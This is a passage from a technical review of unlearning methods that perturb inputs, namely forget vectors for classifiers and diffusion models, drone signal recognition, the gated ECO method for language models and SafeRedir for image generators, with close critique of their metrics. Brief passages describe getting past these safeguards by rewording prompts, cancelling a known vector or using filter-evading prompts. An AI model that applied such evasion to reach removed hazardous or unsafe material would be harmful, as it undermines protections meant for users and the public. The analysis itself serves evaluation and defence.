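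A design used by Hou and colleagues could directly measure how much legitimate training DeconIEP undoes. Their clean model had already trained on some of GSM8K's official training questions, and they produced the contaminated model by training the clean one further on test questions. The correct target therefore includes a legitimate gain, and a treatment that only restores the original base model loses that gain. Researchers could run DeconIEP on this contaminated model, with the original base model as the reference.

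## Forgetting image classes with one shared perturbation

DeconIEP computes a new perturbation for every question, using a generator with hundreds of millions of weights. A forget vector is a much simpler, universal perturbation with the same shape as the image. For CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, it contains 3,072 numbers. Sun and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in December 2024 and extended it to image generators in their November 2026 version.

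The goal is to make a classifier behave as if it had never trained on a certain class or certain images. Computing a forget vector requires only labelled images to forget and labelled images to retain, without a reference model.

### Pushing the right answer below a wrong one

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. Let f_y be the logit of the correct class y, and let f_k be the logit of another class k. The forget loss for one image is

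max{ f_y(x + δ) − max f_k(x + δ), −τ },

where the inner maximum runs over all the wrong classes. The difference inside the braces is the margin by which the correct class leads its closest rival. A positive margin means a right answer and a negative one means a wrong answer. The threshold τ, which is zero or more, sets how far the correct class must fall behind before the loss stops decreasing. Sun and colleagues adapted this loss from a well-known attack on classifiers by Carlini and Wagner.

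Suppose the forget set contains cars, and the classifier gives one photograph of a car the logits 6 for car, 4 for truck and 1 for ship. The margin is 6 − 4 = 2, so with τ = 1 the loss is max(2, −1) = 2. After a few training steps, δ changes the logits to 4, 4.5 and 1. The classifier now predicts "truck", but the loss is −0.5 and can still fall. A few steps later the logits are 3, 5 and 2. The margin is −2 and the loss is at its minimum of −1, so this photograph no longer influences δ, and training can reduce the loss on the others. Sun and colleagues use τ = 1 and found that values of τ from 0 to 2.2 made little difference.

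The full objective is F + λ₁R + λ₂‖δ‖², where R is the average cross-entropy on the retain set with the same δ added to each image. For class forgetting on CIFAR-10, λ₁ is 3 and λ₂ is 1. If δ lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.90 on every retain image, the retain term would grow by 3 × (0.105 − 0.010), or about 0.29. A slightly larger fall in the average margin on the forget set would outweigh that increase. The size penalty is also substantial, since setting all 3,072 entries of δ to 0.05 would add 7.7 to the objective.

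A shared δ is well suited to forgetting a whole class. In the simplest case, δ lowers the car logit on every image, which makes the classifier wrong about cars but doesn't change its answer for a bird, because "car" was not the top answer for that image.

### Four measures of forgetting

Sun and colleagues score each method on four measures, which are also common in work on weight-based unlearning:

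- **Unlearning accuracy** is the share of the forget set that the model gets wrong. Despite the name, it is an error rate.
- **Membership-inference efficacy** is the share of the forget set that an attack takes for images outside the training data. The attack is a small classifier that learns to tell retain images from test images by the model's confidence in its predictions.
- **Retain accuracy** is the share of the retain set that the model gets right.
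- **Test accuracy** is the share of new images that the model gets right. When the target is a class, this measure leaves out test images of that class.

The best value on each measure is the retraining baseline's score, which is not necessarily 0 or 100. The average gap is the mean absolute difference from that baseline across the four measures.

The first two measures overlap when a method uses the margin loss. If an image has a margin of exactly −1, the top wrong class is only 2.7 times as probable as the right one, so the model gives that wrong class a probability of at most 73 per cent. Classifiers are usually almost certain about images they trained on. The attack is therefore likely to classify the perturbed image as unseen, whether or not the model has lost any information about it.

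### Whole classes

Sun and colleagues ran ten trials on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, and targeted a different class in each. The table compares the forget vector with retraining and three methods that change the weights. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, SCRUB uses distillation (training one model to match or avoid another's outputs), and SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

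| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Membership efficacy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.91 | 94.92 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.45 | 81.70 | 98.62 | 92.34 | 12.68 |
| SCRUB | 93.45 | 96.38 | 99.95 | 94.56 | 2.64 |
| SalUn | 96.35 | 98.64 | 98.75 | 92.34 | 2.19 |
| Forget vector | 97.88 | 99.60 | 97.25 | 90.90 | 2.30 |

The forget vector comes closest to retraining on both measures of forgetting but is furthest from it on test accuracy, which drops from 94.92 to 90.90 per cent. Errors on new images of the nine remaining classes therefore rise from 5.1 to 9.1 per cent. The average gap obscures this loss because it gives a point of lost accuracy the same weight as a point of forgetting. An owner who cares most about the remaining classes would prefer SCRUB, although its average gap is larger.

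UAM, a weight-based method that Sun and colleagues added to the comparison later, has an average gap of 1.61, smaller than that of any method in the table. But it is slow, taking 66.5 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3 for retraining and 2.4 for the forget vector. The forget vector is not always faster than weight-based methods. With VGG-16, an older network design, it took 6.2 minutes on larger images, while the weight-based methods other than UAM took 0.3 to 3.6. Its clearer advantage is storage, because the owner keeps one small array for each request instead of another copy of the model.

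On ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, the result depended heavily on the network. With a vision transformer (ViT), the forget vector reached 95.92 per cent unlearning accuracy, and test accuracy was 99.26 per cent, compared with 99.85 per cent for retraining. With VGG-16, unlearning accuracy was only 87.23 per cent and varied widely between classes, and test accuracy was 94.04 per cent, compared with 97.11 per cent for retraining.

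The next table gives average gaps for these two networks and for random forget sets. SSD is another weight-based method, which weakens selected weights.

| Setting | Forget vector | SalUn | SCRUB | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, ImageNet-10, ViT | 1.53 | 4.08 | 1.71 | 13.14 |
| One class, ImageNet-10, VGG-16 | 7.33 | 2.97 | 0.77 | 4.38 |
| Random 10%, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.92 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.70 |
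| Random 10%, ImageNet-10, ViT | 0.69 | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Random 10%, ImageNet-10, VGG-16 | 0.99 | 1.84 | 2.28 | 1.15 |

The figure of 7.33 is calculated from the scores. Sun and colleagues print 6.85, apparently because they mistakenly measured two of the four gaps against the CIFAR-10 baseline. By either figure, the forget vector did worse than all three of these methods in that setting.

### Random images

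In the random tests, the forget set is 10 per cent of the training images, drawn from all ten classes. On ImageNet-10, the forget vector's average gaps are smaller in these tests than in the class tests, but the task is harder and the scores are less informative.

A CIFAR-10 classifier retrained without the chosen images still gets 94.5 per cent of them right, because it has learned from thousands of similar ones. Its unlearning accuracy, the share of these images it misclassifies, is therefore 5.50 per cent, and a method that made the model misclassify all of them would be far from this baseline. Yet the margin loss pushes the model towards misclassifying all of them. The forget vector ends up near the baseline only because the retain loss and the size penalty prevent it from minimising this loss.

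A method can also achieve a fairly good average gap while forgetting almost nothing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set left the CIFAR-10 model with an unlearning accuracy of 0.03 per cent, so it still recognised practically every image it was supposed to forget, yet its average gap was 4.15. The forget vector's average gap was 2.92, which is only 1.23 points better.

More worryingly, the forget vector hardly distinguished forgotten images from retained ones. With the vector added, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified 2.61 per cent of the forget set and 2.67 per cent of the retain set, compared with 5.50 and 0.12 per cent for the retrained model. For the vision transformer with the vector, the rates were 1.08 and 1.03 per cent. Only VGG-16 showed some separation, with 2.27 and 1.71 per cent. The vector seems to have made the CIFAR-10 model and the vision transformer slightly worse on both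 sets, which raises the unlearning accuracy without any selective forgetting.

This is roughly the expected result of a universal perturbation, which cannot reorder the scores of individual examples in a linear model. Two photographs of cars, one in the forget set and one in the retain set, differ in little except the details of each picture. SSD did no better on CIFAR-10. Its unlearning accuracy of 5.54 per cent almost equals that of retraining, but it also misclassified 5.14 per cent of the retain set. The weakness therefore lies partly in the measures, which compare each score with the baseline separately and never compare the forget set with the retain set.

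### New and corrupted images

A class vector should also work on images of the class that were not used to optimise it. Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 test images of the forgotten class. With the vector applied, the model misclassified 98.26 per cent of them, a slightly higher rate than on the training images. The rate was 98.70 per cent for SSD, 97.55 per cent for SalUn and only 21.44 per cent for fine-tuning. The vector's effect therefore generalises to the class as a whole rather than being specific to the training images.

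For random forget sets, Sun and colleagues corrupted the forgotten images before adding the vector. The model then misclassified 78.32 per cent of them under mild Gaussian noise and 85.03 per cent under an elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions. The team counts higher error rates as better. But the retrained model also misclassified 64.73 and 81.43 per cent of the corrupted images, and the fine-tuned model, which recognised nearly all of the clean images, misclassified 56.75 and 81.79 per cent. Most of these errors come from the corruption, so the test shows little about whether forgetting survives it.

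The same problem affects a broader set of tests on weight-based methods. Sun and colleagues applied two strengths of noise, two elastic distortions and a seven-step adversarial attack to models that had forgotten a class through retraining and, in an appendix, through fine-tuning, random labelling or gradient ascent. Unlearning accuracy stayed stable while retain and test accuracy fell. Corruption tends to make a classifier wrong, and unlearning accuracy counts wrong answers on the forgotten class as successes. A harder test would be to search for changes to an image that make the classifier recognise a forgotten class again.

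### Combining vectors for a new request

Each new deletion request would normally need a new optimisation. Sun and colleagues propose a shortcut, in which the owner computes one forget vector δ_k for each class k in advance and then serves a new request with a weighted sum:

δ(w) = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_Kδ_K.

The optimiser now learns only the coefficients w, using the same forget and retain losses plus a penalty on the squared size of w. For CIFAR-10, it learns ten numbers instead of 3,072. This resembles task arithmetic, which combines or removes skills by adding and subtracting differences between models' weights.

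In a first experiment, the images to be forgotten were a random 10 per cent of the training images of two classes, automobile and bird. The team tried coefficients between −0.2 and 0.2 for the two class vectors. The best compromise between unlearning and retain accuracy was −0.1 for automobile and 0.1 for bird. The negative coefficient reverses the automobile vector, even though some automobile images were to be forgotten. The class vectors are therefore better seen as a few useful directions that the optimiser combines to get good scores, rather than as vectors that each remove their own class.

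For random forget sets drawn from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the combined vector reached a membership-inference efficacy of 9.76 per cent, closer to retraining's 11.57 than the 8.26 of a vector learned directly for the request. But test accuracy was already lower with the directly learned vector (90.97 per cent) than with retraining (94.24), and Sun and colleagues report that combined vectors can further reduce accuracy on both the retained and test images, which the model should still recognise. The optimiser can combine only ten directions, each learned to disrupt an entire class, so it has fewer ways to avoid side effects.

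The shortcut also requires computing the class vectors first. At the reported speed, computing all ten for CIFAR-10 takes about 24 minutes, while learning one random-data vector directly takes 6 minutes, so the shortcut saves time only if several requests follow.

### Whether a wrong answer is forgetting

Deliberately making a model misclassify cars can arguably be called forgetting, even though attackers do the same thing and the forget loss comes from an attack. A classifier retrained without cars also gets every car wrong, because it has no examples from which to learn the label. If unlearning means matching the retrained model's behaviour, as Yoon and colleagues propose, then the unlearned model should get cars wrong too.

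Matching the error rate is a weak form of agreement, though, because the wrong answers can still differ. A retrained classifier would probably label most cars as trucks, the most similar remaining class. The margin loss accepts any wrong answer, so it would be just as low if every car were labelled a frog. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) examines how retrained models respond to images of the missing class and builds a membership test on that response. The test exposes weaknesses in existing class-unlearning methods that earlier evaluations had largely missed. Sun and colleagues' own attack uses the model's confidence, so it could miss a telltale pattern in the wrong answers.

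Heatmaps of which parts of a picture most influence the prediction provide a different kind of evidence. On forgotten images, both the forget vector and retraining moved the influential regions away from their locations in the original model, while SCRUB hardly moved them. But a perturbation that merely misleads the network could also move them, and a shift away from the original does not show that the new regions match those of the retrained model.

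Methods that change the weights have a similar problem. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the internal representations of unlearned classifiers with those of retrained ones. A classifier unlearned with SCRUB got every image of the forgotten class wrong and 98.98 per cent of the retained images right, almost exactly like a retrained model. But it scored 0.517 on one measure of internal agreement with a group of retrained models, while another retrained model scored 0.800. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) likewise found that the unlearned models it tested resembled the original model more than the retrained one.

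These leftovers can matter in practice. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes cases where a little further training restores a forgotten class while accuracy on the other classes stays nearly unchanged. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) therefore checks the features as well as the outputs, by testing whether a linear classifier fitted to the features can still recognise the class.

A forget vector leaves the weights unchanged, so recovering the forgotten behaviour takes no further training. Even a user who can only submit images could cancel a known vector by subtracting it first, since (x − δ) + δ = x, unless the owner has converted the perturbation into a weight change. Sun and colleagues don't study such adversaries, but they acknowledge that an attacker who has access to the model and understands the method might bypass the forgetting or reconstruct the forgotten data.

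### From classifiers to image generators

A diffusion model produces a picture from random noise over many steps. At each step, it receives the current noisy sample x and an embedding of the condition c (a class label or a prompt) and estimates the noise in the sample. The sampler then removes part of that noise. The model doesn't output a probability for a correct label that the loss could lower, so Sun and colleagues use a different loss.

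They also perturb two inputs. One part of the vector, δ_x, changes the noisy sample, and the other, δ_c, changes the condition embedding. Both parts are the same for every condition. Let ε(x, c) be the original model's noise estimate. The forget loss moves the perturbed estimate for the forgotten condition, ε(x + δ_x, c_f + δ_c), towards one of two targets:

- **The anchor target** is ε(x, c_a), the original model's estimate for a harmless condition at the same noisy sample. To remove nudity, the team replaced the estimate for "a photo of a nude person" with the one for "a photo of a person wearing clothes".
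- **The negative-guidance target** is ε(x, ∅) − η[ε(x, c_f) − ε(x, ∅)], where ∅ is an empty condition and η is a positive number. If the estimate for one pixel is 0.5 with the forgotten condition and 0.3 without it, then η = 1 gives a target of 0.1, on the opposite side of 0.3. The target comes from ESD, an earlier method that edits a generator's weights.

The retain loss keeps the perturbed estimate for every other condition c_r, ε(x + δ_x, c_r + δ_c), close to the original model's unperturbed estimate, ε(x, c_r).

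Sun and colleagues tested three generators: a small diffusion model (DDPM) trained on CIFAR-10, the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2 trained on ImageNet, and Stable Diffusion v1.4, which takes text prompts. The next table shows the smaller tests they used to choose a design. For the first two generators, it gives the percentage of pictures in which a separate classifier still recognised the forgotten class, followed by the drop in that classifier's accuracy on the other classes. For Stable Diffusion, it gives the number of exposed body parts a detector found in 150 pictures, followed by the drop in the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

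| Perturbed input | Target | CIFAR-10 | DiT | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3 / – | 100 / – | 612 / – |
| Sample | Anchor | 99.3 / 0.17 | 100 / 0.75 | 626 / −0.07 |
| Sample | Negative | 99.3 / 0.00 | 100 / 0.75 | 628 / −0.11 |
| Condition | Anchor | 0.0 / 9.78 | 0.0 / 5.50 | 324 / 0.87 |
| Condition | Negative | 1.0 / 0.17 | 0.0 / 9.00 | 57 / 1.38 |
| Both | Anchor | 0.0 / 9.53 | 0.0 / 1.00 | 298 / 0.05 |
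| Both | Negative | 1.0 / 0.22 | 0.0 / 9.00 | 335 / 1.20 |

Changing only the noisy sample had no useful effect. The sample contains no information about the user's chosen condition until the model starts generating the image, so a shared δ_x cannot single out the forgotten condition. Changing the condition embedding causes the forgetting, and δ_x sometimes repairs part of the damage. The better target depends on the generator, and the team chose negative guidance for CIFAR-10 and the anchor for the other two generators.

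In the full CIFAR-10 test, the classifier recognised the forgotten class in at most 0.8 per cent of the pictures generated with the forget vector. SalUn also suppressed the class, but 97.0 to 99.2 per cent of its pictures showed a single substitute class, such as deer in place of cats. With the forget vector, the most common substitute made up 18.0 to 27.8 per cent. On DiT, the forgotten class was among the classifier's five best guesses for 1.0 to 5.6 per cent of the pictures. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 95.8 to 97.4 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for the original model.

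The nudity results are weaker. In the design test, the chosen vector roughly halved the detections, from 612 to 298. Changing only the condition embedding with negative guidance left 57, but the images matched their prompts less well. An owner whose main concern is nudity might reasonably prefer that version. The chosen vector preserved ordinary use, with a CLIP score of 26.41 on 1,000 everyday captions, compared with 26.60 for the original model. To illustrate successes, Sun and colleagues also selected five prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. For these five, the vector removed all exposed body parts and largely kept the subject and pose.

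How well the model still handled ordinary prompts depended on the retain data. The first Stable Diffusion vector was trained to retain only the prompt about a clothed person, although δ_c affects every prompt. With that vector, the CLIP score fell by 4.47. After the team drew half of the retain prompts from a large collection of everyday captions, the score fell by 0.05.

The balance between forgetting and retaining can also be sensitive to the weights of the loss terms. On DiT, raising the weight of the retain loss from 1 to 10 brought the forgotten class back in every picture. On CIFAR-10, adding a small penalty on the size of δ raised the share of pictures showing the forgotten class from 1.0 to 8.25 per cent. The final vectors for generators therefore have no size penalty, and only the retain loss limits them.

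These vectors are very small. The CIFAR-10 vector has 3,200 numbers, of which 3,072 change the sample and 128 change the condition. The DiT vector has 5,248 numbers. The Stable Diffusion vector has 75,520, mostly because a text prompt has a much larger embedding than a class label. The weight-editing methods in the comparison modify parts of the model with 19 million to 860 million weights. Learning a forget vector took 7 to 23 minutes and used 10 to 11 gigabytes of memory, compared with 14.5 to 28.5 gigabytes for the trained alternatives whose memory use was measured.

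### Radio fingerprints of aircraft

*IPRU* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, April 2026) applies the classifier method to radio signals. Small hardware imperfections give each transmitter a slightly different signal, and a ground station can use this "fingerprint" to recognise a drone. When a drone leaves the fleet or an attacker takes it over, the operator wants the recognition model to forget it without lengthy retraining.

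The team converted recordings of ten types of drone into pictures showing how each signal's energy is spread over time and frequency. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures identified the type with 99.7 per cent accuracy. The forget vector is a pattern that the receiver adds to every picture, and its loss has the same three terms as Sun and colleagues' loss.

Liu and colleagues use "unlearning accuracy" in the opposite sense, for the share of the forgotten drone's signals that the model still identifies correctly, so lower is better. Averaged over the ten drones, the results were:

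| Method | Forgotten drone identified | Other drones identified | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.68% | 99.70% | – |
| Retraining | 0.00% | 99.79% | 110.45 |
| SCRUB | 2.38% | 99.79% | 40.06 |
| Forget vector | 0.64% | 99.19% | 19.08 |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for the forget vector, 1.41 and 99.41 per cent. All three unlearning methods had a membership-inference efficacy of 100 per cent, so this measure does not help to choose between them.

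Accuracy falls much less than on CIFAR-10, probably because the ten types of drone are easier to tell apart than ten classes of photographs. Two choices in the procedure also favour the forget vector. The team set the loss weights separately for individual drones, and the algorithm checks δ against the test set during training and stops when the scores pass fixed thresholds. The team therefore evaluated the vector on data that had helped to select it.

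Liu and colleagues also combined vectors to make the model forget two drones at once. With a vector learned directly for the pair, the model correctly identified 0.80 per cent of the two drones' signals and 99.53 per cent of the others. With a weighted sum of existing vectors, it correctly identified 3.34 per cent of the two drones' signals and 99.25 per cent of the others, but this method took 21 minutes instead of 37. As with photographs, combining existing vectors somewhat reduced accuracy on what the model should retain, and here it also made the forgetting less complete.

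In access control, misclassifying a drone instead of forgetting it creates a security risk. The classifier has ten possible answers, all known drones, and the margin loss is satisfied when any wrong one scores highest. A captured drone could then pass as a legitimate member of the fleet. Retraining on the other nine drones would not solve this on its own, because a classifier without a "none of these" answer would still give the captured drone another drone's name. Liu and colleagues intend the forgotten drone's signals to look like those of an unauthorised device, but in their accuracy figures, any wrong name counts as a success. An operator would need to know how often the system rejects the drone.

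## Perturbing only the prompts that ask for forgotten material

A forget vector changes every image that a classifier receives, so it also reduces accuracy somewhat on the classes it should not affect. A gate avoids most of this loss by passing requests unrelated to the forgotten material to the frozen model unchanged.

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECO, an early form of the idea for language models. In January 2026, *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) introduced a more selective system for image generators.

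### Counting a gate's errors

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 concern the forgotten subject. Suppose also that the gate misses 2 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other 9,900. Then 2 requests about the forgotten subject reach the model unperturbed, and the gate flags about 50 harmless ones.

The gate lets 99.5 per cent of harmless requests through untouched, but about a third of the 148 requests it corrupts are harmless. If only 0.1 per cent of requests concerned the subject, the gate would still corrupt about 50 harmless requests while catching 10 on the subject.

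Someone who wants the forgotten material can also reword the prompt and try again. If each new wording had an independent 2 per cent chance of getting past the gate, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded.

### Training ECO's gate

ECO's gate is a small language model, either RoBERTa or a Llama model with about a billion weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on prompts from the forget and retain sets to estimate the probability that a prompt belongs to the forget set. Forget prompts are usually much rarer than retain prompts (40 against 3,960 in the smallest task), so training penalizes errors on them more heavily.

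The gate flags a prompt when this probability reaches a threshold chosen on separate data. The team also tried conformal prediction, which uses that data to decide which labels are plausible for each prompt. If both "forget" and "retain" are plausible, the gate flags the prompt.

The choice matters most when training examples are scarce. In one test, the team trained a gate for hazardous science questions on 100 questions about biology, 100 about cybersecurity and only 2 about chemistry.

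| Rule | Forget questions missed | Retain questions flagged | General questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| More probable label | 26.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| Tuned threshold | 27.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Conformal prediction | 12.5% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

Error rates were far lower with more balanced training data. A gate trained on synthetic questions and given a tuned threshold missed 0.9 per cent of the real hazardous questions and flagged 0.7 per cent of 41,297 general ones. Tuning the threshold did not always help. For a gate that detected law questions, it raised the share of general questions flagged from 0.1 to 8.7 per cent.

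A gate can also get a low error rate for the wrong reason. The hazardous questions came with a line naming their subject, and Thaker, Maurya and Smith found that ECO's original gates relied on that line instead of the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues then removed the line, generated 3,000 more realistic training questions and trained a new gate.

### Corrupting the prompt

ECO's perturbation is crude. One version adds random noise with standard deviation σ, the perturbation strength, to the first coordinate of each selected token's embedding. Another sets some of the coordinates to zero. For questions about authors, a second classifier picks out the tokens in names so that ECO corrupts only the name instead of the whole question.

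Random noise did almost nothing in the linear example, but it works here because it is much larger. The team's demonstrations use values of σ up to 15, whereas DeconIEP changed no coordinate by more than 0.001. Noise of this size makes part of the question unreadable rather than steering the model towards a particular answer.

The only number to learn is σ. The developer chooses a target score, such as 25 per cent on questions with four options, which is what guessing would achieve. Let d(σ) be the gap between the corrupted model's score and the target. ECO estimates how this gap changes with σ by running the model at two nearby strengths:

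slope = [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ,

and then replaces σ with σ − η × slope, where μ and η are small fixed numbers that set the spacing and the step size.

For example, suppose σ is 5 and the model scores 45 per cent at σ = 4 and 35 per cent at σ = 6. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, so with μ = 1 the slope is −0.05. With η = 20, σ rises to 6. The procedure requires the model's answers but no gradients through the model, and it finishes before the system goes into use.

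The gate first checks each prompt. If it flags the prompt, ECO corrupts the selected embeddings and the frozen model answers from the corrupted versions. In most timing tests, the process added no more than 21 milliseconds per request, but it added 85 milliseconds for the author questions that also needed the name finder.

### Fictitious authors

TOFU is a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. A retraining baseline therefore takes little compute, since researchers only have to repeat the fine-tuning without the forgotten authors.

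The main measure, forget quality, is based on a truth ratio for each forgotten question. This is the probability the model gives to several wrong answers, relative to the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test compares these ratios with those of the retrained model. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is close to 1 when the test finds no difference and close to 0 when the difference is clear.

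The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after forgetting 10 per cent of the data. Overlap is the share of the original answer that reappears, in order, in the model's reply. Gradient difference and NPO change the model's weights to lower the probability of the forgotten answers while training on the remaining answers.

| Method | Probability of original answer | Overlap | Forget quality | Utility |
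|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9897 | 0.974 | 0.00 | 0.626 |
| Retraining | 0.1476 | 0.395 | 1.00 | 0.610 |
| Instruction to forget | 0.8235 | 0.504 | 0.00 | 0.488 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0000 | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.582 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.1207 | 0.238 | 0.08 | 0.500 |
| ECO, random noise | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.623 |
| ECO, zeroed coordinates | 0.0998 | 0.307 | 0.97 | 0.624 |

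Zeroing coordinates comes close to retraining on every measure. Random noise also scores fairly well on forget quality, but it makes the original answer about 500 times less probable than retraining does. The truth ratio compares answers with one another, so it can stay normal even when all of them become improbable.

ECO's replies show the same problem. When asked for the name of an author born in Kuwait City, the model invented one, as a retrained model might. But a user would notice that something was wrong when it gave an empty reply to another question and answered one about an author's prizes with "I'm just an award giver."

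Later tests by other teams are less favourable. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) applied ECO to Llama 3.1 8B and found leaks in 12.75 per cent of replies to direct questions about forgotten authors, compared with 58.5 per cent when the model was instead instructed to forget. But ECO's replies scored only 0.05 for plausibility, compared with 0.23 for the instruction. On indirect questions, 13.85 per cent of ECO's replies leaked, but they were more plausible, scoring 0.44.

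*Divergence Decoding* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.65 for ECO, compared with 0.78 for retraining. ECO's utility was 0.62, relative to 1.00 for the original model. ECO does not alter unflagged prompts, so a loss this large must come either from wrongly flagged prompts or from a utility measure that also penalises garbled replies about the forgotten authors.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) groups ECO with soft prompts, which researchers have also tried on TOFU.

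### Hazardous knowledge in a hundred models

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This knowledge comes from pre-training, and retraining a large model without it is expensive, so the usual target is chance accuracy, 25 per cent. This is a rough substitute for a retraining baseline, since a model without the dangerous knowledge might still beat chance by ruling out some options.

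The next table gives Zephyr 7B's accuracy, and MMLU tests its other knowledge. RMU is a weight-based method that pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random direction.

| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| Instruction to forget | 63.2 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| RMU | 29.7 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
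| ECO | 24.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 58.9 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues chose σ for this one model, using 100 synthetic questions, and reused it for a hundred models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion weights. Across the 78 general-purpose models, average accuracy fell from 64.3 to 25.0 per cent in biology, from 46.3 to 24.7 in chemistry and from 42.4 to 25.2 in cybersecurity. After perturbation, every score across all hundred models was between 21.5 and 27.7 per cent. The computation needed to learn σ does not grow with the size of the model, which is an advantage over retraining weights.

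The consistency across models is not very surprising. The gate's only input is the text, so its decisions don't depend on the model. The corruption then has to be strong enough to make the question unreadable, which would force any model to guess.

A related experiment on forgetting economics supports this explanation. Several models scored exactly 35.8 per cent because the corrupted prompts pushed them towards option D, which is correct for about 35 per cent of the questions. A model that had never been trained on economics would be unlikely to answer this way.

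The gate's advantage is clearest for neighbouring subjects. When RMU made Zephyr forget law, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 74.1 to 37.0 per cent, while with ECO it stayed at 74.1. The ECO figure may be slightly too high, because according to the team's error counts the law gate flagged 8 of the 108 jurisprudence questions, which should have lowered accuracy by a few points. The accuracy figure and the error counts may come from different versions of the gate.

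### Copyrighted text

For copyrighted text, Liu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to reproduce the first Harry Potter book or BBC News articles from February 2024. The baseline was each model before this fine-tuning. They scored each model's output for similarity to the original text on four measures, then averaged the differences from the baseline's scores.

With OLMo 7B, ECO reduced this gap from 71.2 to 1.5 for the news articles and from 74.7 to 2.1 for the book, with no loss on general benchmarks. A weight-based method that penalised drift on the retain set reduced the book's gap further, to 1.0, but lowered the model's average benchmark score from 52.6 to 47.4.

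ECO can also overshoot. With Llama 2 7B, the gap for news articles was still 11.3 because the output resembled the articles much less than the baseline's did.

The news gate was trained only on headlines, which were also the test prompts, so the results don't show whether it would recognise a sentence pasted from the middle of an article. The book's gate was trained on individual sentences and should handle such requests better. It wrongly flagged about 0.7 per cent of passages from other books.

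### Prompts a model can answer but not repeat

To see what survives the corruption, Liu, Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat a prompt word for word and, separately, to answer it. As σ rose, fifteen models lost the ability to repeat the prompt but still produced fluent replies. The team calls the corrupted tokens "ghost tokens".

In one example of this pattern, Llama 3 70B received a computer security question about where to place a canary value, a number that reveals tampering with a region of memory called the stack. With σ = 1, the model could still repeat the question almost exactly. With σ = 15, it said it would repeat the text but produced none. Yet when asked to answer the same corrupted question, it explained what a stack is.

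Zeroing one fifth of the coordinates left even more of the question intact. The model failed to repeat the question but restated nearly all of it in its answer. With half of the coordinates zeroed, it interpreted the message as a string of emojis.

A model's failure to repeat a perturbed prompt is poor evidence that the perturbation has removed the prompt's content. Some information about the topic still reaches the model, and at moderate perturbation strengths this can be enough for a relevant answer. A developer should therefore choose σ by testing the model's answers.

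### How much the corruption adds in ECO

ECO's noise does not depend on the subject of the prompt, so only the gate limits the damage to prompts that ask for forgotten material. The gate could also withhold the answers without any noise, by returning a fixed reply such as "I don't know".

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this alternative. On TOFU, fixed replies had an overlap of 0.021 with the original answers, compared with 0.307 for ECO and 0.395 for retraining. On the news articles, fixed replies left a gap of 11.3, compared with 1.6 for ECO. The gate alone is enough to keep the material from the user, but the corruption makes the replies more like those of a model that never learned it.

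The team justifies this extra step on privacy grounds. A retrained model tends to invent an answer about a person it doesn't know, so a fixed refusal reveals that someone trained the gate to recognise that person. The argument holds only if the replies look natural, because empty or garbled replies also reveal the gate.

Corruption also makes false alarms more harmful. In the invented example, about 50 people with harmless questions would receive confident nonsense. After a refusal, they would at least know to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. For hazardous knowledge, where the provider has no reason to hide that a filter exists, a plain refusal seems better.

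### Redirecting prompts for pictures

SafeRedir is designed to keep the harmless part of a flagged request. If someone asks for a naked woman by a waterfall, the image should show a clothed woman by the same waterfall. Liu, Chen and colleagues built it for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested it on nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches.

The detector runs during image generation and uses three inputs: the prompt's embedding, the current noisy sample and the number of the denoising step. The sample can show unsafe content that is not apparent from the prompt's wording, but only in later steps, because early samples are almost pure noise. On MMA, a collection of prompts designed to evade filters, a detector using only text was right at 51.7 per cent of the steps, while one using all three inputs was right at 74.7 per cent.

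A single alarm at any step triggers the redirection, and by that standard the full detector caught 99.6 per cent of the MMA prompts. The same rule lets false alarms accumulate. If a detector wrongly flagged a harmless picture at 0.5 per cent of steps, independently each time, it would flag 22 per cent of harmless pictures at least once in 50 steps. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the detection rate on unsafe prompts doesn't measure how often the detector flags harmless pictures.

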